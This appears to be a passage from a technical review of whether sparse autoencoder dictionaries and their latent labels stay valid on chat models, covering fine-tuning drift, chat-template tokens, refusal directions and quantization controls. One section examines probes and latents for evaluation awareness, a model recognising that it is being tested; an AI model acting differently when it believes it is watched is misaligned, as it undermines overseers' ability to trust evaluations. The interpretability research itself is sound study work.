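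$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\, \hat{x}_{chat})}{\mathrm{MSE}(x_{chat},\, x_{base})}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{base} \cap F_{chat}|}{|F_{base} \cup F_{chat}|}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, and $\hat{x}_{chat}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. $F_{base}$ and $F_{chat}$ are the sets of latents that fire on the same token in the base and chat models.

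The explained ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A value below 1 means that the dictionary's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. This test is fairly easy to pass here because the tokens were chosen for having base and chat activations that differ. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of $c$, the squared distance between them is $2(1-c)$ times their squared length, which is 20% at the cutoff of 0.9. An explained ratio of 0.5 then corresponds to a reconstruction error of 10% of the squared length, or 20% at a cosine of 0.8. The result still shows that the dictionary can describe activations that fine-tuning has moved a long way, which the drift hypothesis requires.

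The intersection ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If 100 latents fire in each model and $s$ of them are the same, the ratio is $s/(200-s)$, so this range means that about 18 to 67 of the 100 latents stayed active.

An overlap this low could mean that the dictionary describes the chat model's activations badly, or that the chat model uses different latents to represent the same text. Galichin and colleagues chose the second explanation because the reconstructions were still good. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an example of the first in CLIP, an image-and-text model. Standard fine-tuning removed about 80% of the latent overlap and pushed FVU above 1, meaning the reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation.

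The drift result is narrower than its summary suggests, because the ratios cover only the 13–17% of tokens that changed most. The researchers give no figures for the other tokens, where the overlap is probably higher. They also used only web text, so the ratios measure how latents respond when the model changes, but not what they do in a conversation.

The intersection ratio also counts a barely active latent as much as a very active one. Suppose five latents fire on a token in the base model, one at strength 10 and four at strength 1. In the chat model, the strong one still fires at 10, but four different latents fire at strength 1. The ratio is 1/9, or 0.11, near the bottom of the reported range, even though the strongest latent, which someone reading the labels would notice first, hasn't changed.

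### Nearly parallel activations, different latents

Chopra used a measure that takes strength into account. The experiment started from the chat version of Gemma 3 1B and used Google's public dictionaries for that version, so the results concern further training of a chat model, not the step from base to chat. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school maths problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and writing structured calls to software tools. For each token in held-out examples of each task, Chopra computed the cosine similarity between the activations before and after fine-tuning, and between the full lists of latent strengths before and after. The results below are for layer 22 of 26 and the largest dictionary, which has 262,144 latents.

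| Task | Training examples | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

(Chopra's introduction gives 0.509 for MultiNLI, but the results table gives 0.557.) The change was smaller in early layers. At layer 7, MultiNLI training left the raw activations at 0.996 and the latents at 0.874. Much of the change happened quickly. The layer 22 latents had already fallen to 0.740 after the first 400 examples.

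In the tool-calling run, 50 examples moved the raw activations about as far as 2,000 examples did on the other tasks, though the run had only 13 test examples. Its raw activations changed slightly more than those of the refusal run, but its latents changed much less. The cosines for raw activations and latents can therefore rank two runs differently, even with the same model, layer and dictionary. Each task had its own test text, which could account for some of the difference.

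Latents crossing their thresholds are one reason for the gap between the two cosines. Another is a large part that both activations share, as a small example shows. Take two activations that share a part of length 10 and each have another part of length 2, at right angles to the shared part and to each other:

$$x = (10, 2, 0), \qquad y = (10, 0, 2), \qquad \cos(x,y) = \frac{100}{104} \approx 0.96$$

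The parts that differ have nothing in common, but the large shared part keeps the cosine high.

A dictionary can remove much of that shared part. The encoder in Chopra's dictionaries subtracts a fixed vector, learned in training, before it computes any latents. Suppose this takes 8 off the first coordinate. The vectors become $(2,2,0)$ and $(2,0,2)$, and their cosine is $4/8 = 0.5$. If the dictionary has one latent for each coordinate, the cosine of the latents is also 0.5. Real dictionaries have thousands of latents with thresholds, which can raise or lower the cosine, but the subtraction alone can explain a fall from 0.96 to about 0.5.

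Chopra interprets the gap as a massive divergence that is visible in the dictionary but not in the raw activations, but the example suggests that both numbers may describe the same difference, with the raw cosine also including a large part that hardly changes. Measurements by Delisle and Tan imply that Gemma 3 1B has such a part, a single direction that carries about half of the variance at layers 7 and 13 and about a quarter at layer 22. Consistent with this, the raw cosines were highest at layers 7 and 13. Subtracting the average activation before computing the raw cosine would give a fairer comparison, but Chopra doesn't report one.

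Even so, a cosine of 0.557 is low. The strongest latents affect a cosine most, so a few weak latents switching on or off can't lower it that much. On the average MultiNLI token, some strong latents must have switched on or off or changed their relative strengths, or very many weak ones must have changed together.

### From changed activity to changed meaning

The overlap between the tokens a latent fires on before and after fine-tuning can be the same whether or not its label stays accurate. Suppose a latent labelled "apologies" fires on 100 tokens of a test text before fine-tuning, and 90 of them belong to apologies. After fine-tuning, it fires on the same 100 tokens and 200 others. If 180 of the new tokens belong to apologies, the label is still 90% accurate, and the latent now fires on apologies it used to miss. If the new tokens all belong to polite greetings, the label is only 30% accurate.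 The overlap is one third in both cases, because 100 of the 300 tokens were in the original set.

A latent can also switch on or off without either kind of change. If its threshold is 1 and it reached 1.1 on a half-hearted apology, a slight drop to 0.9 after fine-tuning turns it off. The label still describes what the latent responds to, but an inactive latent is now weaker evidence that the text contains no apology.

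The drift hypothesis covers changes in both how strongly a latent fires and the contexts in which it fires. The difference matters a great deal for labels, though not for reconstruction. A dictionary may keep working on a chat model because fine-tuning has given old latents new uses, and the old labels for those latents would mislead. The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues suggests that some latents do acquire new uses, but the intersection ratio can't show how common such latents are.

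Fine-tuning may change only a minority of latents by a large amount. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on a set of maths problems and measured how far each latent's activation shifted at layer 25. The shifts were concentrated in a small subset of latents. This is compatible with a low overlap between the latents that fire before and after fine-tuning, since many latents can switch on or off with only a small change in activation. Anyone rechecking labels after fine-tuning could reasonably start with the few latents that shifted most.

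Chopra moved activations along the main directions in which fine-tuning had shifted them, recorded which latents switched on or off, and used those latents' Neuronpedia labels without checking them. A language model then sorted the labels into seven categories. At layer 22, code was the largest category for both MultiNLI (40%) and the maths problems (25%). Chopra concludes that fine-tuning disturbs latents unrelated to the task.

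The evidence for this is thin, because the 40% is four latents out of ten. The argument also depends on the labels holding on the new task's text. If a latent labelled as code really responds to any rigidly formatted text, it could well flip on MultiNLI's fixed layout, and that would seem surprising because the label was too narrow.

Chopra's claim that safety training acts mainly on early layers rests on counts that are set by the method's selection rule. For WildJailbreak, the paper counts 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, the reverse of the pattern in the tool-calling and maths runs. But the method takes the ten most frequently flipped latents for each direction it flags as unusual, and it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the counts had to be 30 and 10. The cosine of the latents is lower at layer 22 (0.707) than at layer 7 (0.898), as in the other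 three tasks, which suggests more change at the later layer.

### Would any small change do the same?

If latents flip easily, almost any change to the model would lower the overlap, so we could learn little about fine-tuning in particular from a low overlap. Neither paper has a control for this. Galichin and colleagues compare the base model only with the chat model. Chopra moves activations only along directions that come from fine-tuning, not along random directions by the same distance.

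A simple control would add a random vector to each activation from before fine-tuning, matching the length of the change that fine-tuning made, and measure the overlap again. On its own, this would probably disturb individual latents too little. Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 dimensions, and a random vector has on average only about 3% of its length along any given direction. In Chopra's MultiNLI run, the change from fine-tuning was roughly 28% as long as the activation. A random change of that length would typically move the activation along any one latent's encoder direction by less than 1% of the activation's length. Training concentrates its changes in fewer directions, so it can disturb particular latents much more.

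A better control would give the model the same amount of training on ordinary text. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* to study what happens when models train on their own output. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B this way for five rounds, trained copies of both on equal amounts of real text, and counted only the difference between the two versions of each model as an effect of the synthetic text. Researchers could test a base model's dictionary in the same way on two copies of the model, one trained on instructions and the other on more web pages.

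No one has yet run such a test on chat models, so the closest evidence comes from changes that aren't meant to alter a model's concepts. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to fewer bits, a common way to save memory, and kept the dictionary and the text the same. For each latent that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens, Duan correlated its activations before and after rounding.

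| Bits per weight | Mean correlation per latent | Latents with a correlation above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.966 | 99.1% |
| 7 | 0.943 | 81.3% |
| 6 | 0.891 | 51.3% |
| 5 | 0.764 | 27.7% |

Rounding to six bits barely changed the model's ability to predict text, which got 4% worse by one measure and 3% better by another. No latent's correlation fell below 0.5, so rounding altered the latents' firing patterns but left them recognisable. By comparison, the Mistral model that the course team studied had a mean correlation of 0.958 after fine-tuning on maths. The models and dictionaries differ, but this suggests that fine-tuning can disturb latents less than rounding does.

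Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, compressed activations and ran them through an unchanged dictionary. The compression methods ranked in nearly the same order by how well the latents agreed with the originals as by the distance between the original and compressed activations. At least for that kind of change, comparing latents adds little to measuring how far the activations moved. Chopra's refusal and tool-calling runs suggest that this may not hold for fine-tuning, since the run with the smaller raw change had the larger change in latents.

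Different latents can also fire when only the text changes and the model stays the same. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". The noun still named the same kind of object, but adding adjectives typically switched off 20–60% of its latents, with larger losses for more adjectives. The 40–80% that stayed active overlaps with the roughly 18–67% that the intersection ratios imply for the tokens that fine-tuning changed most. The comparison is loose because an adjective changes the content a little and the dictionaries were of different types.

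Bolik's team also examined lost latents that had been active at earlier layers. On the noun, about 80% of these now had values close to zero before the threshold was applied, and few had strongly negative values. Most had faded below the threshold rather than being actively suppressed. This looks more like a weakened response than a change in what the latents mean.

Both studies suggest that labels are more at risk when their latents fire weakly or when the labels scored poorly to begin with. In Duan's six-bit test, only 5% of latents in the lowest quarter by peak activation kept a correlation above 0.9, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Bolik and colleagues found that lost latents usually had slightly worse label scores than those that stayed. Most labels are also based on strong activations, so after a small change to the model, a label is probably more trustworthy when its latent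 fires strongly.

Retraining the dictionary on the changed model doesn't necessarily repair the individual latents. When Gupte and colleagues retrained it, reconstruction recovered almost completely in both of their models. In Pythia, however, probes that used only the best few latents still detected concepts less well than in the twin trained on real text, while probes that used every latent did about as well. The information was still present but spread over more latents, so each one carried less of it. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind.

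## How do chat templates and control tokens change what latents respond to?

Most of the comparisons so far ran a base model and its fine-tuned version on plain web text. In a conversation, a chat template surrounds every message. Latents can fire on the template's control tokens, and those tokens can change how latents respond to nearby words, but a label written from web pages doesn't cover either effect.

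### What the template adds

*Gemma* (2024) illustrates the template for Google's Gemma models with an exchange in which the user writes "Knock knock." and the model replies "Who's there?" The table lists, in order, what the model reads before it replies. Researchers often count positions backwards from the first token of the reply, which is position 0.

| Position | What the model reads | Does ordinary web text contain it? |
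|---|---|---|
| | Marker that opens the text | **No**, though models usually read it before any text, web pages included |
| | Marker that opens a turn | **No** |
| | The word "user" | Yes |
| | Line break | Yes |
| | "Knock knock." | Yes |
| −5 | Marker that closes the turn | **No** |
| −4 | Line break | Yes |
| −3 | Marker that opens a turn | **No** |
| −2 | The word "model" | Yes |
| −1 | Line break | Yes |

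The words and line breaks in a chat template are also common on the web, but they serve a different purpose there. A line break on a web page usually ends a paragraph or a list item, while the line break at position −1 is the last thing the model processes before it generates the first word of its reply.

Removing the chat template before applying the labels would not solve the problem. Google's developers warn that Gemma's chat models will very likely produce worse text without it, because they were always fine-tuned with it.

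### Why information about a whole message collects at the markers

A token's activations can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the marker that closes a message is the first token where the model can represent the complete message. The marker looks the same in every conversation, which should make it easy for later tokens to attend to, and it has no text content of its own to represent.

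Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt generally worked best, but reading only the closing marker at position −5 worked about as well. The researchers suggest that the model gathers information about harmful content at that marker.

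This information also affects what the model writes. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder, a single dictionary for two models, on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Of the latents found only in the chat model, 40% fired mainly on template tokens.

They then gave the later layers of the chat model the base model's activations, keeping the chat model's own only at template tokens. Near the start of a reply, this removed half or slightly more of the difference between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. Adding about 1,600 of the most chat-specific latents to the base activations at every token had earlier removed half. The chat model's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the few template tokens, although a considerable part of the difference remained.

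A latent may respond to the meaning of a whole message but fire on a marker rather than on any of the words that carry that meaning. Top examples from web pages can't show this use, because web pages have no such marker. Examples from chats could also mislead, because a labelling model might label the latent "end of a user's turn" if only the marker is highlighted. That label would describe the token correctly but leave out what the latent represents.

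Dictionaries trained on web text also reconstruct chat templates' special tokens badly. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models on either the Pile or conversations in the model's own template. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the squared error on special tokens was about 13 times as large after training on the Pile as after training on conversations cut into blocks of the same length. It was about 23 times as large as with the paper's proposed method, which keeps each conversation separate. Most of the improvement over the Pile therefore came from changing the training text, not from keeping conversations separate.

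Averages over all tokens can hide this. For one Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct dictionary, overall error was only about 20% higher with training on the Pile than with the proposed method. These dictionaries were trained on only 41 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, so longer training might reduce the errors, but more web text would still contain no turn markers.

### A few tokens with enormous activations

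The July 2024 test excluded abnormally large activations. In Mistral-7B Instruct, where the cutoff was about three times the average activation norm, these occurred on only 0.22% of tokens. Of these activations, 53% were on the beginning-of-sequence token and 46% were on line breaks. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, all of them were on the beginning-of-sequence token.

When the researchers left the outliers in, the base dictionary explained only 32.2% of the variance on Mistral-7B Instruct, down from 60.9%, and its mean squared error rose from 1,327 to 724,350. The chat model's own dictionary still explained 69.4%, although it too was trained only on the Pile. A dictionary can evidently learn to reconstruct a model's outliers from web text. The base dictionary failed because it was applied to the other version of the model, whose outliers it had not been trained on.

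The number of active latents is more worrying for anyone reading labels. Including the outliers raised the average from 126 per token to 170. If they account for the whole rise, each outlier activated about 20,000 of the dictionary's 131,000 latents (44 extra latents per token divided by the outliers' 0.22% share of tokens). A list of 20,000 labels can't meaningfully describe a line break. A tool that ranks latents by their highest activation in a conversation could also put these latents above the ones that respond to what people wrote.

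Excluding specific tokens from training helps only with those tokens. Lieberum and colleagues excluded beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens when they trained the Gemma Scope autoencoders. Those autoencoders therefore never learned to represent the beginning-of-text token, and their labels shouldn't be trusted on it. A filter based on activation norm removes line breaks with very large activations but keeps any control token whose activation norm is normal. The main 2024 test used no chat template, so it doesn't show how large the activations on turn markers are.

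### How a template can push a latent across its threshold

The template can also affect how latents respond to ordinary words, because the model can use the markers when it processes any later token. This could make a label wrong even though the latent and its threshold stay the same.

Suppose a JumpReLU latent has the label "medical advice" and a threshold of 2.0. Before the threshold, its value $u$ is the sum of a contribution from the content and a contribution from the template:

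$$f(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > 2.0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad u = u_{content} + u_{template}$$

| Text | Content | Template | Total | Does the latent fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal tea recipe on a web page | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | No |
| The same recipe in a chat | 1.5 | +0.8 | 2.3 | Yes, without medical advice |
| Dosage instructions on a web page | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | Yes |
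| The same instructions in a chat | 2.5 | −0.8 | 1.7 | No, despite medical advice |

The label is correct for both web pages but wrong for both chats. The template could raise the latent's value at one position and lower it at another, so the label could be wrong in both ways for the same latent.

Text with a content value of 6 would activate the latent in every case. The strongest examples could therefore look just as convincing in chats as on web pages even if the label failed on weaker ones, so checking only a latent's top chat examples would miss the problem. Under TopK, a template could have a similar effect by strengthening other latents enough to displace this one.

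### Latents that follow a dataset's layout

Formatting can also mislead people who choose latents by comparing two sets of prompts. Smith and colleagues looked for latents that separated harmful requests in the HarmBench safety test from harmless ones in Alpaca. One of the best seemed to be a latent for question marks. It worked because Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The researchers then removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

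The researchers noticed the problem here because the latent's description was accurate. If they had named the latent after the prompts it separated, they might have called it "harmless request", a label that would have failed on harmful questions.

A similar problem affects research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Test prompts often come from benchmarks with a fixed layout, such as a question with four lettered options, while examples of ordinary use come from chats. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated layout from purpose by collecting both test prompts and ordinary requests in both benchmark and conversational layouts. It used a language model to rewrite real user messages as benchmark questions, and took its conversational test prompts from the opening lines of a dialogue-reasoning test.

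Devbunova first trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. The probe classified 94.5% of user messages rewritten in a benchmark layout as tests, but none of the test prompts rewritten as conversation. Rewriting user messages in a formal tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. After training on tests and user messages in both formats, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the user messages in benchmark layout and recognised every conversational test prompt.

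The first probe's failure is stronger evidence than the second probe's success. The second probe may have partly learned to recognise the four collections that supplied both the training and test examples, since the opening line of a dialogue test gives little sign that it is from a test.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) used Devbunova's prompts in a small exploratory study of latents in the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. They found no latent that cleanly represented being tested. No latent had a cosine similarity above 0.198 with the direction their probe used to separate tests from ordinary use, and most latents that differed greatly between the two groups seemed to reflect formatting. They inferred the link to formatting mainly from the tokens that the latents promote, which is weak evidence of what activates them. The average activations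 on each kind of prompt are more informative.

| Prompts | Layout | Purpose | Latent 547 | Latent 134 | Latent 15800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Test | 1.6 | 34.9 | 12.3 |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | Benchmark | Ordinary use | 2.7 | 33.3 | 1.7 |
| Opening lines from a dialogue test | Free-form | Test | 44.6 | 49.3 | 0.04 |
| User messages | Free-form | Ordinary use | 13.8 | 44.1 | 1.0 |
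| User messages in a formal tone | Free-form | Ordinary use | 46.6 | 37.1 | 1.1 |

Latent 547 looked like a candidate for evaluation awareness because its average activation was 23.1 on test prompts and 15.9 on the others. Nayan and colleagues viewed its activations token by token on example prompts and concluded that it responds to question-and-answer scaffolding. The averages suggest nearly the opposite, because the latent barely activated on benchmark layouts and activated strongly on free-form text, whatever the text's purpose. It may fire on a few scaffolding tokens, but that can't be its main response.

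The difference between test prompts and ordinary use came from the original user messages, which scored only 13.8. Rewriting them in a formal tone raised their score to 46.6, slightly above that of the conversational test prompts. The latent therefore depends on both layout and tone, so "being tested" would be a poor label for it.

The results for the other two latents are less clear. Latent 134 fired somewhat more strongly on test prompts than on other prompts with the same layout, but changing the layout had a larger effect than changing the purpose. Latent 15800 fired on real benchmark questions and hardly at all on user messages with the same kind of layout, so layout alone can't explain its activity. But it also did not fire on the dialogue test. It promotes words for "statement" in several languages, and some benchmark questions involve judging whether given statements are true, so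 it may respond to that type of question.

### Telling a role from a layout

Conversational roles raise the same difficulty. If a latent fires throughout a model's replies and is labeled "the assistant is speaking", it might represent the assistant's role or just react to the markers that come before every reply.

A format-swap test can distinguish latents that respond to the role from latents that respond to the layout. The first swap keeps the content and changes the format, for example by printing the same exchange as a magazine interview. A role latent should keep firing, while a layout latent should stop. The second swap keeps the format and changes the content, for example by filling the model's turn with a shopping list or a stranger's diary. The layout latent should keep firing, and the role latent should weaken or stop. Both swaps are needed, because a latent that fires on nearly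 everything would look like a role latent in the first, and one that needs both the role and the markers would look like a role latent in the second.

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. It looks for latents in Gemma 3 4B that distinguish the default assistant from a character the model plays or a story it writes. Many candidates fired on the five template tokens between the user's message and the reply, where they might have reacted to a fixed phrase in the prompt. The researchers therefore replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" in the role-play prompts and reworded the story requests. In a harder check, they gave the model the opening of a story to continue. A latent passed only if it stayed active in at least 40% of samples under each variation.

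Two of the surviving latents at layer 9, 4360 and 133, rarely fired when the model answered as the default assistant (7.7% and 4.3% of samples, respectively) but fired in every sample where the user asked for a story. When the model only had to continue a story, latent 133 still fired every time, but latent 4360 fired in 20.5% of samples. Latent 4360 therefore seems to respond to a request to begin a story, and latent 133 to the story itself.

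Latent 4360 fires mainly on the line break at position −1. The label "line break" would describe the token correctly but leave out that the latent carries information about the user's request.

Changing the content while keeping the format also suggests that latent 133 responds to more than layout. In ordinary messages with no role-play or story instruction, it fired in 23% of samples where users expressed stress and 16.2% where they expressed anger. In some of the samples where it fired, the model replied in a theatrical style, even adding stage directions. Reducing the latents behind this style moved such replies back towards the assistant's usual manner.

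But Danilov and colleagues ran all of these tests inside Gemma's chat template. They changed the wording of the instructions but not the control tokens, so latent 133 might still depend on the template. A fairer test would check whether the latent fires in a different format in which the model still behaves as the assistant. Removing the template would not show whether the latent depends on it, since a chat model without a template may stop acting as an assistant, and a latent that represents that role should then stop firing too.

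## Which chat concepts does a dictionary trained on web text miss?

A chat model has to recognise things that rarely matter on a web page, such as a request for help with something dangerous or a question the model lacks the information to answer. If a dictionary has no latent for one of these concepts, it also has no label for the concept, and someone reading the active labels won't see that anything is missing. Refusal is the best-studied case. Researchers can measure how a model represents refusal without using a dictionary, then compare the dictionary with that measurement.

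### The refusal direction

The measurement needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Researchers run the chat model on both and record the activation $x$ at the last token before the reply, which is the line break at position −1 in Gemma's template. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

$$r = \overline{x}_{harmful} - \overline{x}_{harmless}$$

Anything common to both sets, such as the template, largely cancels out, leaving the average difference between them. This one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses, according to earlier work that Galichin and colleagues build on.

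The direction can also pick up accidental differences between the prompts, such as the question marks that Smith and colleagues noticed. Galichin's team used the same two sources, Alpaca for harmless requests and HarmBench for some of the harmful ones, so their direction may partly reflect phrasing.

To see how a dictionary represents refusal, researchers replace each activation with its reconstruction and take the same difference. The decoder's constant term $b_{dec}$ cancels, which leaves a sum over latents:

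$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\overline{f}_{i,\,harmful} - \overline{f}_{i,\,harmless}\right) d_i$$

Here $\overline{f}_i$ is the average activation of latent $i$ on one set of requests, and $d_i$ is that latent's decoder direction. A dictionary with a latent for refusal should approximate $r$ closely with very few terms.

### One model, two kinds of training text

Later in 2024, the group that ran the July transfer test used this measurement to compare two dictionaries for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The dictionaries otherwise matched, with 32,768 latents, 400 million training tokens, and the same settings and middle layer. The group also wrapped the Pile documents in Qwen's chat template so that both dictionaries had seen control tokens.

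| Test text | Training text | Latents per token | Rise in loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 0.39 | 81.2% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 75 | 0.50 | 75.4% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.28 | 80.8% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 71 | 0.62 | 74.2% |

On each kind of text, the dictionary trained on the other kind explained about six or seven points less variance. Judging by these figures alone, the Pile dictionary might seem slightly worse but usable on chats.

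The gap was far wider for refusal. The researchers ranked each dictionary's latents by how much their average activation differed between harmful and harmless requests, then found the combination of the top latents' decoder directions that came closest to $r$. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the LMSYS dictionary. Even with all the latents, the Pile dictionary's full reconstruction $\hat{r}$ was less similar to $r$ than the LMSYS dictionary's.

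The figure of 32 depends somewhat on the ranking, which places latents higher the more their activity changes, even if their directions fit $r$ poorly. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction was 25271, but it wasn't among the top three in the ranking. Fewer than 32 latents might have been enough with a better way of choosing them.

The researchers also looked at which text in about four million tokens of LMSYS activated the main latents. A positive difference means a latent fires more on harmful requests.

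| Training text | Latent | Difference | Where it fires in chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 25840 | +1.55 | Control tokens at the end of a harmful request |
| LMSYS | 16770 | +0.92 | The same position, often after sexual content |
| LMSYS | 11816 | −0.79 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 9542 | +1.18 | Control tokens, often after an assistant's reply |
| Pile | 26531 | +0.99 | Line breaks and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
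| Pile | 12276 | −0.84 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Pile | 25271 | Not given | Words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and the text around them |

The LMSYS latents divide requests in a way that matches the decision the model has to make. Latent 25840 fires when a harmful request is complete and the reply is about to begin. Latent 25271 seems to represent mentions of harm in general, so it would probably also fire on a news report about a bombing. Even an accurate label for it wouldn't show whether the user had asked for anything.

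Harmful requests activate latent 26531 much more than harmless ones, perhaps because some harmful requests concern chemicals. A label written from web pages would probably mention chemistry or line breaks, so someone searching the labels for refusal would miss this latent.

These descriptions come from a quick reading of top examples, and the researchers warn that some may be wrong. They also trained only one dictionary on each dataset. Given what Paulo and Belrose found about random starting weights, another run on LMSYS might divide harmful requests differently. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the training text than for any particular latent, because the LMSYS dictionary did better on every measure of refusal they tried.

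#### The text mattered more than the model

The researchers trained two more dictionaries on the base version of the same Qwen model, one on the same Pile tokens and one on the same LMSYS chat tokens, and tested both against the chat model's refusal direction. The base model's LMSYS dictionary reconstructed that direction better than the chat model's Pile dictionary did. It also had a latent closer to the direction than any in the chat model's Pile dictionary.

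Even a dictionary trained only on the user instructions in LMSYS reconstructed refusal better than the Pile dictionary did, with 100 million training tokens instead of 400 million. Its training data contained no replies, so it can't have learned the concept from examples of assistants refusing.

The result for the base model also shows that a model can represent a concept that its dictionary misses. The base Qwen model had no chat fine-tuning, but when it read chats, its activations contained a direction close to the one that the chat model uses for refusal. A dictionary could learn that direction if its training text activated it often enough. Qwen may be an unusually favourable case, though. If its pretraining data contained a lot of conversation, as Galichin and colleagues suspect of Qwen2.5, its base version may represent harmful requests better than most base models do.

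### How often a concept has to appear

The Qwen researchers attribute this to harmful instructions being much rarer in the Pile than general text about harm. A dictionary with about 32,000 latents has lower training error when those latents represent common patterns rather than rare ones.

Templeton and colleagues measured this effect in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each name, they found the five most active latents, had Claude label them, and asked a person whether any label specifically named the concept. Names that were common in text like the dictionaries' training data usually had a latent, and rare ones usually didn't.

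The point at which a concept had an even chance of getting a latent was similar across categories. It was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, meaning those that fire at all:

$$p_{50\%} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{live}}$$

By this rule, a dictionary with a million live latents has a 50% chance of including a concept that appears about once in a million tokens. If every latent in the Qwen dictionaries were live, each dictionary would have the same chance of including a concept that appears about once in 33,000 tokens.

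The choice of training text could greatly affect whether a dictionary learns a concept. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one chat in 50 contains a harmful request and chats average 500 tokens. The concept then appears once in 25,000 tokens, often enough for a small dictionary to learn it. If only one web page in 10,000 contains such a request and pages average 1,000 tokens, the concept appears once in ten million tokens. A dictionary trained on those pages would need about 400 times as many latents to have the same chance of learning it.

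*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a much larger dictionary to chats. It has 2.1 million latents, 64 times as many as the Qwen dictionaries, and was trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, 340 times as much as theirs. By the same rule, it could include concepts that appear only once in two million tokens. So the failure of a small Pile dictionary on refusal doesn't show that a very large one would fail too. The Qwen researchers wondered whether a wider dictionary would solve their problem, but they didn't train one.

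The rule comes from names that are easy to count, whereas harmful requests are harder to count because they have no fixed wording. Templeton and colleagues also trained their dictionaries on text much like Claude's own pretraining data, so they couldn't tell whether a rare name lacked a latent because it appeared too seldom in the dictionary's training text or because Claude had hardly learned it. The Qwen experiment separates these explanations, at least for refusal. It kept the model the same and changed only the dictionary's training text, which was enough to change what the dictionary could represent.

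A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept that the model handles well. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton's team found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The reconstructions may still have captured the boroughs without latents, because several broader latents can together specify one concept. In the team's example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

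The same could happen with a harmful request. A web-text dictionary might represent it with one latent for mentions of weapons and another for the end of a question. Both labels would be correct, but they would also be correct if the user had asked how to report a suspected bomb, so a reader couldn't tell from them that the request was harmful.

### Missing, or repurposed?

Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal, and their account seems to contradict the Qwen result. They argue that fine-tuning produces refusal by making existing latents fire in new situations, which would mean that a dictionary trained on web text already contains the latents needed to represent refusal.

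They used their middle-layer dictionary, trained on the base Gemma 2 2B with SlimPajama. For the base model and the chat model separately, they picked the latents whose average activation rose most on harmful requests. They then combined each group's decoder directions, using only positive weights, to match the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. The table gives the resulting cosine similarity.

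| Number of latents | Chosen in the chat model | Chosen in the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were in both groups. Galichin and colleagues conclude that the chat model has repurposed a different set of existing latents for refusal. In both studies, intervention tests showed that the directions that matched refusal better in the reconstructions also had more influence on whether the model refused.

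A cosine of 0.51 is well above chance, since the best combination of 64 random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.17. But the latents still reconstruct the refusal direction poorly. The best fit captures a share of the direction's squared length equal to the square of the cosine, which is 26% for the latents chosen in the chat model and 12% for those chosen in the base model.

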